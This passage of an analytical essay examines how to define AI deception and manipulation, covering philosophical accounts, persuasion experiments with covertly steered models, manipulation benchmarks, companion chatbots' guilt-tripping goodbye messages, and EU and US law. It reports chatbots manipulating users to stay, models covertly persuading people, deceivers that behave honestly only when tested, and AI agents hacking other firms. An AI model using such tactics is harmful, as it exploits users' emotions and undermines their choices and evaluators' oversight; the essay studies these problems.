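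For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between sets of probabilities, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice can matter in borderline cases. For example, a credence of 0.79 is slightly closer to 0.6 than a credence of 0.4 is if we measure by subtraction, but slightly further away if we use Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Choices are harder to place on a scale, so Tarsney only ranks them. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option she would consider worse, under semi-ideal conditions, than the one she would otherwise have chosen. The chatbot's claim that it had "saved up so much" could therefore deceive a user without manipulating her, if she believed it but went to bed anyway.

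### Honest mistakes

Berger objects that a definition like this can't distinguish deception from error. In one example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She shows John the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday too. Mary has not deceived John, because she believed it herself, but she has moved him away from what he would have believed if he had seen the correct date.

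In Berger's example for language models, a chatbot tells a user there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but the chatbot was trained on forum posts whose writers claim there is, and something like a belief that they are right guides its answer. When the user asks for a source, the chatbot convinces her by linking to one of these posts. She would have rejected the claim if she had checked the official emoji list, so the answer is deceptive under Tarsney's definition.

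Errors can also count as manipulation. The travel chatbot that gave the wrong train time led its user to leave home too late, a choice she would not have endorsed if she had seen the timetable. Kenton and colleagues would call this a mistake, unless giving wrong times raised the system's reward.

One can reply that the definition is meant to identify statements that need correcting, and the traveller misses her train either way. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) similarly define deception by the false beliefs that a system induces. They admit that this is broader than ordinary usage, but argue that mere errors are still worth studying. They distinguish "strategic" deception, in which a model responds to incentives to mislead, but warn that it is often unclear whether a model is doing this.

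The reply is good enough for a safety team deciding what to fix, though the team will still need to know the cause. An up-to-date timetable would correct a travel chatbot that misleads people by mistake, but not one that has learned to sell taxi rides. The reply works less well for a regulator who announces that a company's product manipulates people, because the public will take this to mean more than that the product gives wrong answers.

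### Tricks that lead to a good choice

A chatbot could have the opposite habit to the one in the goodnight case. When a user is still typing at one in the morning, it writes, "Everyone at work will see what a state you're in. Again." She feels ashamed, though she has done nothing shameful, and goes to bed. Because she would agree after some thought that going to bed was the right choice, the chatbot has not manipulated her into it under Tarsney's definition.

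Many people would disagree. Susser and colleagues, for example, think the friends who secretly used articles about calories to keep someone sober manipulated him, even though he made a better decision by his own standards. If the chatbot had invented an early meeting to get the user to bed, Tarsney could at least call the statement deceptive. But a chatbot can make a user ashamed of herself without saying anything false about the world.

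Tarsney prefers to judge manipulation by its outcome because definitions based on bypassed reasoning also seem to cover harmless influence, such as trusting a reliable adviser without deliberating. Barnhill's ideals avoid this problem because they allow reasonable trust but still count shaming someone into sex as bypassing reason. An account based only on outcomes cannot explain what is wrong with the chatbot that shames its user, even though the user would have good reason to complain.

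### Deceivers that adapt

Berger also argues that definitions based on behaviour miss what makes strategic deception dangerous. Imagine two systems that sometimes mislead people. One keeps track of what its listener already believes and what evidence she can check, and adapts its story to fit. The other repeats a few misleading lines by reflex. The first is more likely to succeed with a new listener, but Tarsney's definition doesn't distinguish between them, because both make deceptive statements.

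Berger accepts that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever is happening inside it. But Berger thinks evaluators will raise fewer false alarms if they look for the internal states behind strategic deception than if they count every misleading statement. They may also catch deception that behavioural tests miss, since a skilled enough deceiver could behave honestly whenever it is tested.

The point about testing is more serious, because evaluators who judge a system by its effects can use only the effects they observe. But the two views conflict less than they seem to. Berger acknowledges that Tarsney defines deceptive statements, not strategic deception, and Tarsney accepts that a system's internal states could help predict its effects. An evaluator could use the effects to decide what counts as harm and look inside the model to estimate where else that harm might occur.

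### Ten thousand participants

Tarsney suggests measuring how misleading a system is by comparing what people believe or choose before seeing its output, what they believe or choose afterwards, and what they endorse once they have the relevant information and time to think. Researchers usually measure less than this. Tarsney estimates that the comparison would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model.

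In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues made the first two measurements on a large scale, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants in the finance part divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and those in the health part chose between two invented food supplements.

Participants gave their opinion on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third read information cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers explained at the end that the petitions, donations and investments were not real.

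The model had a covert goal in both groups that talked to it, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In one group, the system prompt also asked for manipulative cues, which the researchers call "explicit steering". They call the version without that request "non-explicit steering". The information cards were also one-sided, so the experiment compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided written material.

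Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from trying to influence someone in a way that undermines her reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if she changes her beliefs or behaviour in a way that is against her interests. They estimated process harm by counting replies that contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm.

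The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% in the other group. The two groups' outcomes on policy did not differ significantly, although the explicit-steering group should have changed their minds more often if the cues were what persuaded people. Both groups were more likely than people who read the cards to change or strengthen their views on policy and to agree to sign a petition.

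The results differed in the other domains. In finance, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards on most measures, and explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering only at strengthening views people already held. In health, explicit steering changed more people's minds than either alternative, while non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views. The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and another country, 22 showed a significant difference.

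Individual cues did not predict success in a simple way either. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it maligned other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Still, the researchers have good reason to conclude that the number of manipulative cues doesn't predict how many people a model will influence.

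The study's definition of manipulation includes the word "deliberately", but none of its measurements test whether the model acted deliberately. The researchers counted cues in the model's words and changes in the participants. They could be sure only of their own intention, since they had given the model its goal in both conditions. The experiment therefore resembles version A more than B or C.

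The study also omits Tarsney's third measurement. Suppose two participants start at 40 on the policy scale, and the model moves one to 55 and the other to 90. The researchers would record both as having changed sides. If both would have settled on 60 after studying the question properly, the model brought the first participant closer to her considered view and misled only the second. Akbulut and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed her mind in response to good arguments.

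### Benchmarks without human listeners

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators test models on fixed sets of scenarios, known as benchmarks. In June 2026, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding published a benchmark in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* that doesn't require intent. They say they follow Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but they leave out "deliberately". They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions, and they explicitly make no claims about what a model intends or believes.

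Researchers put six models through 13,590 runs in six environments. In one environment, the model sells a product and has a list of the product's known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program checks each answer against the list and marks it as accurate, misleading or false. Because the test compares answers with known facts, it needs no theory of machine minds.

The six models ranked very differently from one environment to another. The average rank correlation between pairs of the first five environments was only 0.055, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. A good score on a sales test therefore doesn't show that a companion app is safe.

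Some of the scores do not clearly measure manipulation. In one environment, six agents decide how much to pay into a common fund, and the main measure is how little the tested model contributes. A model that openly announced it would pay nothing would get the worst possible score, even though it misled nobody. In another, a committee assesses job candidates, and the main measure is how strongly the model favours one of them in its private ratings, before it has tried to influence anybody. A benchmark that does not test for intent needs some other way to separate manipulation from selfishness and bias. It could use the effect on a listener, but these two measures leave that out.

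*CogManip*, also from June 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines manipulation as strategic and covert, and the AI judge that scores each conversation also reads the model's written thoughts for signs of "latent strategic intentions". Its researchers tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user, and scored them for 15 strategies. They also scored how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Models with higher manipulation scores met much less resistance (a correlation of about −0.89), and emotional blackmail had the strongest link to lower resistance of any strategy.

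This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind result, in which guilt was associated with failure. There are at least two reasons to trust the simulated result less. The correlation is based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging can hide a lot of variation between conversations. Simulated users may also give in when real people would not.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can stand in for people in studies of belief change. In the study, 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics and reported how their views had changed, and six language models predicted each person's response. The predicted views changed more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.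 Predictions improved when the models were given each person's real starting opinion, although the size of the errors still varied a lot. A benchmark that measures effects on simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to the effects on real ones.

### What keeps people after a goodbye

Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, but De Freitas and colleagues studied almost exactly the goodnight case. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A company that wanted to intervene just as people are leaving would therefore often have a clear signal of when to do so.

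They then had a language model play the user in six popular companion apps. It chatted briefly and said goodbye 200 times in each app, and two of the researchers classified the app's replies to the goodbyes. PolyBuzz replied with an emotionally manipulative message 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%.

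To test whether such messages work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the average for each reply.

| Chatbot's reply | Seconds spent after the reply | Messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
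| It needs the user and begs her not to leave | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| The user is leaving without giving an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| It grabs her arm and forbids her to go | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| It has one more thing to say before she goes | 97.8 | 3.60 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Everyone in a group read the same line, so the chatbot did not have to adapt to anybody. Even a fixed reply can evidently affect people, though Berger may be right that adaptable systems are more dangerous.

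The participants also rated their feelings after the chatbot's reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people who received the other replies wrote more messages. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% replied politely, for instance by reassuring the chatbot.

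Time spent is therefore a poor measure of manipulation on its own. The begging reply increased the average by about 26 seconds, and someone who spends that long being polite to a chatbot may not think afterwards that she made a bad choice. Applying Tarsney's definition would require knowing whether participants were glad they had stayed, but the researchers did not ask them. The closest evidence is that most of the people in the sample were still trying to leave.

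People are also poor at spotting the most effective tactic. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how they would react to an app that used it. The begging and arm-grabbing replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, warn others about it, or support legal action. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on these responses, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about the more obvious tactics.

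### Curiosity or guilt at bedtime

The chatbot's line in the goodnight case combines three of the tactics in the experiment. "Oh, already?" suggests that the woman is leaving too soon. "I'd saved up so much to tell you" hints that she will miss something, and "I should be used to it by now" implies that she is responsible for the chatbot's feelings. Judging by the experiment, the second is probably the most effective at keeping people talking, although the last is the most obvious guilt trip.

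This matters for accounts that depend on how an influence works. If she stays out of curiosity, her guilt is a side effect, and Barnhill's point that she has nothing to feel guilty about doesn't explain why she stayed. The better complaint is that the chatbot made her curious about something that didn't exist. Under Tarsney's definition, an investigator doesn't have to determine which feeling kept her there, which is an advantage because she may not know herself.

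The experiment may underestimate the effect of guilt, though. Its participants had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues doubted that guilt would have much effect so soon. In another experiment, they found that "one more thing" worked about as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but they did not make the same comparison for guilt. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could respond to guilt quite differently.

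De Freitas and colleagues do not know why the apps produce these messages. They mention optimisation, developers' prompts and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) as possible causes, which roughly correspond to versions A to C. The large differences between apps suggest that a company's choices have some influence, but do not show which choices matter. On Character.ai, where users create many of the characters, a clingy goodbye might even come from the user who wrote the character's description. An investigator who accepts Tarsney's definition can decide whether the messages are manipulative without answering these questions, but would still have to consider them when deciding how to stop the messages.

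A company could run a small version of Tarsney's test by having the chatbot reply to a random half of goodbyes with the reproach and to the rest with a plain good night, then comparing how long people stay. The next day, it could explain to some of the users who received the reproach how such chatbots work and ask whether, looking back, they would rather have gone to bed. If most of them would not endorse their choice to stay up, the reproach is manipulative, whether it came from an instruction, a reward or a novel.

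The answers would probably vary. Suppose 70% of users would rather have gone to bed, but the other 30%, perhaps the loneliest, are glad they stayed. Tarsney's definition concerns what a statement tends to do to the person who receives it, but it does not specify whether to work out that tendency from all users or only from users like the recipient. If the woman in the goodnight case belongs to the 30%, the reproach could be manipulative judged by its effect on all users, but harmless company judged by its effect on users like her.

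## What the law asks to be proved

Legislation determines what a regulator must prove when she receives a complaint about a companion chatbot, so she can't simply adopt Tarsney's definition of manipulation or anyone else's. The requirements differ between fields of law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. Its wording refers to both purpose and effect, and lawyers disagree about how the two relate.

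### The wording of the European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. It therefore covers both developers, whom the Act calls providers, and deployers. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the system also meets three further conditions:

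1. It deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
3. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

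An effect is enough to meet the second condition, but the first requires a purposeful technique. A chatbot that distorts people's behaviour without anyone intending it to might therefore escape the ban.

It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones. The Commission treats the two separately, and understands deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. On that reading, a regulator who can show that a system deceived its users doesn't need to show purpose.

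Unlike Susser and colleagues, the Act does not require the influence to be hidden. The part of its preamble that explains the ban, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. A guilt trip can therefore qualify even if the user recognises it. But the woman in the goodnight case could have closed the app, so a company would probably argue that she was able to resist.

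### From "in order to" to "the effect"

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was much closer to an intention-based account. It covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. The 2021 wording would have excluded version B of the goodnight case on two separate grounds, because the reproach is not subliminal and nobody used it in order to distort anything.

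Recital 29 still partly reflects the earlier approach. It says there may be no basis for assuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors beyond the company's control. A similar sentence in the 2021 draft made sense because the ban then depended on intention. Under the final Act, an effect can be enough, so it is harder to see why anyone would need to assume an intention.

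The recital is clearer that intent to harm is not necessary. Intending harm is different from intending to distort behaviour. A company that makes its users feel guilty so that they keep talking intends to change what they do, but it may hope that they come to no harm.

### Systems that nobody meant to manipulate

In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". For example, it says, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, or because such techniques earn good ratings when developers train it on human feedback.

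The Commission fits these cases under the word "purposefully" by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The phrase is obscure, since aims normally belong to somebody. But the Commission also says that the objective in the second condition may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. It relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. A quasi-intention inferred from the training objective would probably be enough.

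The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider built to help people live healthily. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, and they could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, the ban applies even though the provider wanted the opposite. However, the Commission adds that the provider must have failed to take appropriate preventive measures.

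Precautions also matter to an exception for "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour. Such behaviour does not count as purposefully manipulative if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Suppose two companies release chatbots with the same incidental habit of reproaching users, but only the first company tested for such habits and tried to remove them. The exception protects only that company, although the reproach is no more purposeful in the second company's chatbot. This may be fair to companies, but it makes "purposefully" depend partly on whether someone was negligent.

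A court could reject this reading. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the guidelines, the bans should also be interpreted narrowly, because companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company could argue that a narrow reading of "purposefully" excludes purposes that no person had.

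### The dispute over "purposefully"

Summaries of the guidelines disagree about intent. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads them as not requiring human intent to deceive. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that either the provider or the deployer must intend to cause significant harm. The second summary must be wrong on this point, because both the guidelines and recital 29 say that intent to cause harm is not required.

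Before the Commission wrote its guidelines, Franklin and colleagues tried to give "purposefully" a technical meaning, using three of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues describe: incentives, intent and covertness. On their reading, a regulator should look for a system that gains reward by aiming for an outcome through a particular action, while people have little awareness of how it is influencing them. They say that a system aims for an outcome if:

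- it could have acted differently;
- it can recognise when the outcome happens;
- it predicts that its action will lead to the outcome; and
- the outcome is to its advantage.

This test and the Commission's exception both try to exclude accidental manipulation. Franklin and colleagues examine the system's behaviour, which fits the word "purposefully" better than examining the provider's precautions. But their test would be harder for a regulator to apply, because it requires evidence of what the system predicts. They also acknowledge that covertness is an imperfect guide to manipulation, because people can be well aware of a guilt trip.

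Krook instead looks for the purpose in people, or infers it from what the product is for or what its designers could have foreseen. Krook argues that the Act in effect treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, and calls this circular because a developer then intends whatever it could have foreseen. But Krook also thinks the word "purposefully" sets an exceptionally high standard.

The main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow says he would still be alive without them. Krook points out that the company's direct aim was to create a friendly and engaging product, which is very different from the outcome, and that the man's death did not serve its interest in keeping his attention. A regulator therefore cannot build a case on the company's intent. The regulator could more easily argue that the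 harm was foreseeable, since such cases are now on public record, but would still have to show that the chatbot caused the death of a man who was already in severe distress.

Krook also suggests looking at the user's intention. This could work when someone uses a chatbot to help commit a crime, but not when the user is the person harmed.

The final Act probably requires less to be proved than Krook suggests. Krook's analysis relies on a recital from Parliament's 2023 draft, and its summary of Article 5(1)(a) mentions the objective of distorting behaviour but not the effect. Still, Krook gives a good reason to doubt that judges will find a purpose in the system itself. Courts and patent offices have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors, and in a British case the system was described as a "highly sophisticated tool". Judges who see a chatbot as a tool may require proof that a person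 had the purpose.

### The goodnight case under Article 5

Version A easily meets the purpose requirement, because the deployer designed the reproach to keep people from leaving. Advertising the app as a friendly companion would not help the deployer, because the Commission distinguishes a system's manipulative objective from the purpose stated in its documentation, and expects that companies will hide the manipulative objective.

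Version B closely resembles the Commission's example of a system that learns to manipulate from human feedback, except that the developer rewarded length of use instead of ratings. Training reinforced the reproach because it raised the score, so it would be odd to call it incidental. Franklin and colleagues' reading would also require an investigator to find out whether the model predicts that a reproach will make the user stay, or produces one without predicting its effect.

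Version C is the hardest to classify. It seems to fit the Commission's other example exactly: a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. But a phrase copied from novels is also a natural example of incidental behaviour, so the result may depend on whether the developer took suitable precautions. Under Franklin and colleagues' test, the reproach would probably not be purposeful, because the model gained no reward from it.

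A regulator could avoid this difficulty by focusing on the chatbot's claim that it had "saved up so much" to tell the woman. If the claim is a deceptive technique, the regulator need not prove purpose under the Commission's reading. The company might answer that the claim was only a hallucination, a false statement the model produced by mistake. Under the guidelines, incidental hallucinations may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards.

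The regulator must also show material distortion. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding, among other things, how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. The woman probably lacked that understanding, but the impairment has to be substantial. The regulator would normally ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets. If that test is unsuitable, for instance because the system tailors its messages to each person, the regulator may consider particular individuals instead. She does not have to prove that the distortion has already happened.

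All three versions would probably fall outside the ban because twenty minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. The Commission gives less weight to short-term, reversible effects unless they occur frequently. It says a companion system that uses human-like features to increase engagement is outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Its examples of psychological harm include a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result.

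If the reproach came every night and the woman became dependent on the app or developed insomnia, the answer could change in all three versions, because recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. The deployer in version A may have the worst intentions and still not break this rule, because the harm condition depends on what happens to users.

Intent can still affect the punishment. Under Article 99 of the Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. If the app caused significant harm, the deployer in version A might therefore pay more than the developer in version B.

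### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation remains. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026.

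The new bans deal with intent more clearly than the ban on manipulation does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to a provider if its system is intended to generate the banned material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of generating the material.

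If legislators had written the ban on manipulation in the same way, nobody would need to ask whether a technique can "objectively aim" at anything. The deployer in version A would be covered because of its purpose. In versions B and C, the regulator would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the reproach, whether it occurs reliably, and what the developer did to prevent it.

No enforcement case had clarified "purposefully" by October 2026. Authorities could enforce the ban from August 2025, but about a year after the ban began to apply, a second post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that none had announced any action. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Act's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026)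 reported that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms.

Another part of the Act may also cover manipulation. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks its new rules address. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, so the AI Office could ask what a developer did about manipulation without first proving that anyone was manipulated.

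### Consumer law

Consumer protection law usually does not require intent. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision she would not otherwise have made. It requires member states to let courts or authorities stop such practices without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

A 2015 case concerned the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He ended up paying two providers for the same days. The Court of Justice held that a single wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even though the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have worked out the date himself. Under this rule, the travel chatbot that gave the wrong train time could have misled its user even if nothing in its training rewarded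 wrong times.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also show that a practice is deceptive without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, in a way that matters to their choices. But to obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, the agency must show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited what it did.

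The European directive may suit the goodnight case better than the AI Act does because, as the Commission notes, consumer law does not require significant harm. The woman bought nothing when she stayed up, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a decision the directive covers. The company's best defence might be that an average consumer knows a chatbot does not save things up to tell her.

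The directive also bans traders outright from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if she doesn't buy. The rule concerns a trader's livelihood, so it would not cover a chatbot that says it is lonely. But it shows that legislators can prohibit an appeal to guilt by describing the message, without requiring proof of the sender's state of mind.

### Trading algorithms

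American securities law takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue under the main anti-fraud provision must prove scienter, a culpable state of mind that includes an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court treated "manipulative" as almost a technical term that implies intentional conduct. In 1980, it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must also prove scienter under that provision. Lower courts generally accept a serious form of recklessness as scienter.

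There is a good reason to require intent for market manipulation. A fund that buys a million shares may push up their price whether it wants to own the company or only wants others to think the shares are in demand. The orders and their effect on the price can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on effects would make it legally risky to place any large order.

The intent requirement becomes difficult to apply when software places the orders. Prosecutors charged Michael Coscia, a futures trader, under a law against spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Coscia's programs placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. Because honest traders also cancel many orders, prosecutors had to show the purpose of Coscia's. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". A jury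 convicted him in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

This is like version A, because a person asked for the deceptive behaviour. Suppose instead that a firm trains an algorithm by rewarding it for profit, and the algorithm learns by trial and error to move prices in its favour by placing and cancelling large orders. No programmer could then testify to a plan. Prosecutors might show that the firm noticed the pattern and kept the algorithm running, but if nobody noticed, they would struggle to find anyone who intended to cancel the orders.

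The EU's Market Abuse Regulation would make such a case easier. It defines market manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, with an exception for legitimate reasons and accepted market practices. A separate directive requires member states to make serious, intentional manipulation a crime. A regulator could therefore fine the firm for what its algorithm did, even if no one at the firm had committed that crime.

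## Choosing a definition for blame, regulation or testing

Lawmakers can define a word to suit their purpose. In 2022, a California appeals court held that the state could protect bumble bees as "fish" because the statute defines fish to include invertebrates. Someone judging whether a chatbot is manipulative might therefore wonder whether she must find out what manipulation really is or may choose whichever definition serves her task.

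### True definitions and useful ones

Klenk describes two criteria for choosing a definition. Under the narrow criterion, a definition is good if it captures every case of manipulation and nothing else, even if no one can use it. The broad criterion also includes the definition's moral and practical consequences. Klenk does not choose between them, but argues that the definition a company adopts affects what it builds. A design team that thinks manipulation must be hidden will look for concealed influence and may never examine an obvious guilt trip.

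The philosopher Sally Haslanger gave a well-known defence of something like the broad criterion. In a 2000 paper on gender and race, she distinguished asking what people mean by a word from asking why we want the concept and what version of it would serve us best. She later called the second kind of inquiry "ameliorative" because it tries to improve the concept. Haslanger wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight injustice, so she defined being a woman partly in terms of social subordination, though she knew that most speakers don't use the word that way.

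Pepp, Sterken and colleagues tentatively favour an ameliorative approach to manipulation. Their concept, which has an explanatory condition but doesn't require intent, is useful in practice because it picks out systematic sources of bad influence, which we want to stop. If a reproach persists in a system because it works on people, it will probably work on other users too, whatever the developer intended. A regulator who uses this concept also doesn't have to guess what an engineer wanted, or whether a model wants anything.

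The philosopher Judith Simon makes a similar choice about deception in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, a post on the Blog of the APA. She argues that unintended deception can do the same harm as intended deception, that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, and that requiring intent makes it harder to hold developers responsible. She compares deception with discrimination, which can also be intended or unintended. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race is guilty of disparate treatment, while a hiring test that disadvantages one group can amount to disparate impact even if nobody wanted that result.

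The comparison supports Simon, but American employment law does not treat intentional and unintentional discrimination alike. The law widened the concept of discrimination to include the unintentional kind, but kept a separate name for it, disparate impact. An employer can defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, and federal law reserves punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

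Widening the concept of manipulation without such distinctions would be risky because people commonly use the word, unlike "fish", to express moral disapproval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A regulator who adopts an intent-free definition can avoid some misunderstanding by describing what happened, for instance that the app made people feel guilty for leaving and that training reinforced this behavior because users stayed longer.

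A definition that serves a task is also only as good as the task. A company whose guilt trips are easy to see could decide that only hidden influence is manipulative, which would serve its purpose of getting through audits smoothly. The regulator's choice is better only if her purpose is one that users have reason to share, such as protecting them from influence they would object to if they understood it.

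### Talking loosely about machines

Pepp and colleagues also consider a "dismissive" view, which holds that whether machines literally manipulate anyone doesn't matter much, as long as calling them manipulative helps us make sense of our dealings with them. People often talk about machines this way. When a driver says that the satnav wants her to turn into a river, her passenger understands her without thinking that the satnav is malicious. Telling a friend "That app is so manipulative" may likewise be a good warning.

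Loose talk is less useful to someone who has to decide a case. A company facing a fine for manipulation will ask which literal facts justify the fine, and the regulator will need a definition to answer. Ordinary speakers may also mean such talk literally. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) describes earlier research in which people could put "knowledge" in scare quotes when attributing it to an artificial agent. Most declined to, and seemed to mean that the agent literally knew something.

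Calling a chatbot manipulative could mislead people who take the word literally. A user might think the app is scheming, then trust it again when an expert tells her that it has no motives. Descriptions of these systems can also change what people believe about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment with 470 participants, found that short videos presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities, such as intentions, people attributed to them. A definition that doesn't require intent lets a regulator call an app manipulative while denying that it schemes, but she will have to state that denial explicitly.

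### What ordinary speakers require

Kneer's own experiment concerned lying. Each of 333 participants in the United States read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. When a guest asks for the manager, Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Whether Ken was human or a robot, 92% of participants said he had lied.

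In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. 75% of participants said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every version, about three in four participants or more attributed an intention to deceive, although they did so more readily for the human than for the robot when the statement was accidentally true. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

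These results suggest that people readily apply an intention-based concept to a machine. But the story told participants what Ken knew and thought, and described the robot as able to make its own decisions, so the results do not show what people would infer from a chatbot's words alone. When Ken's statement was false, about 10% more participants said that he had lied than said that he intended to deceive, so a few may not think that lying requires such an intention. Willingness to attribute intentions also depends on the setting. In another experiment that Kneer cites, people who accepted a machine's painting as art still denied that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

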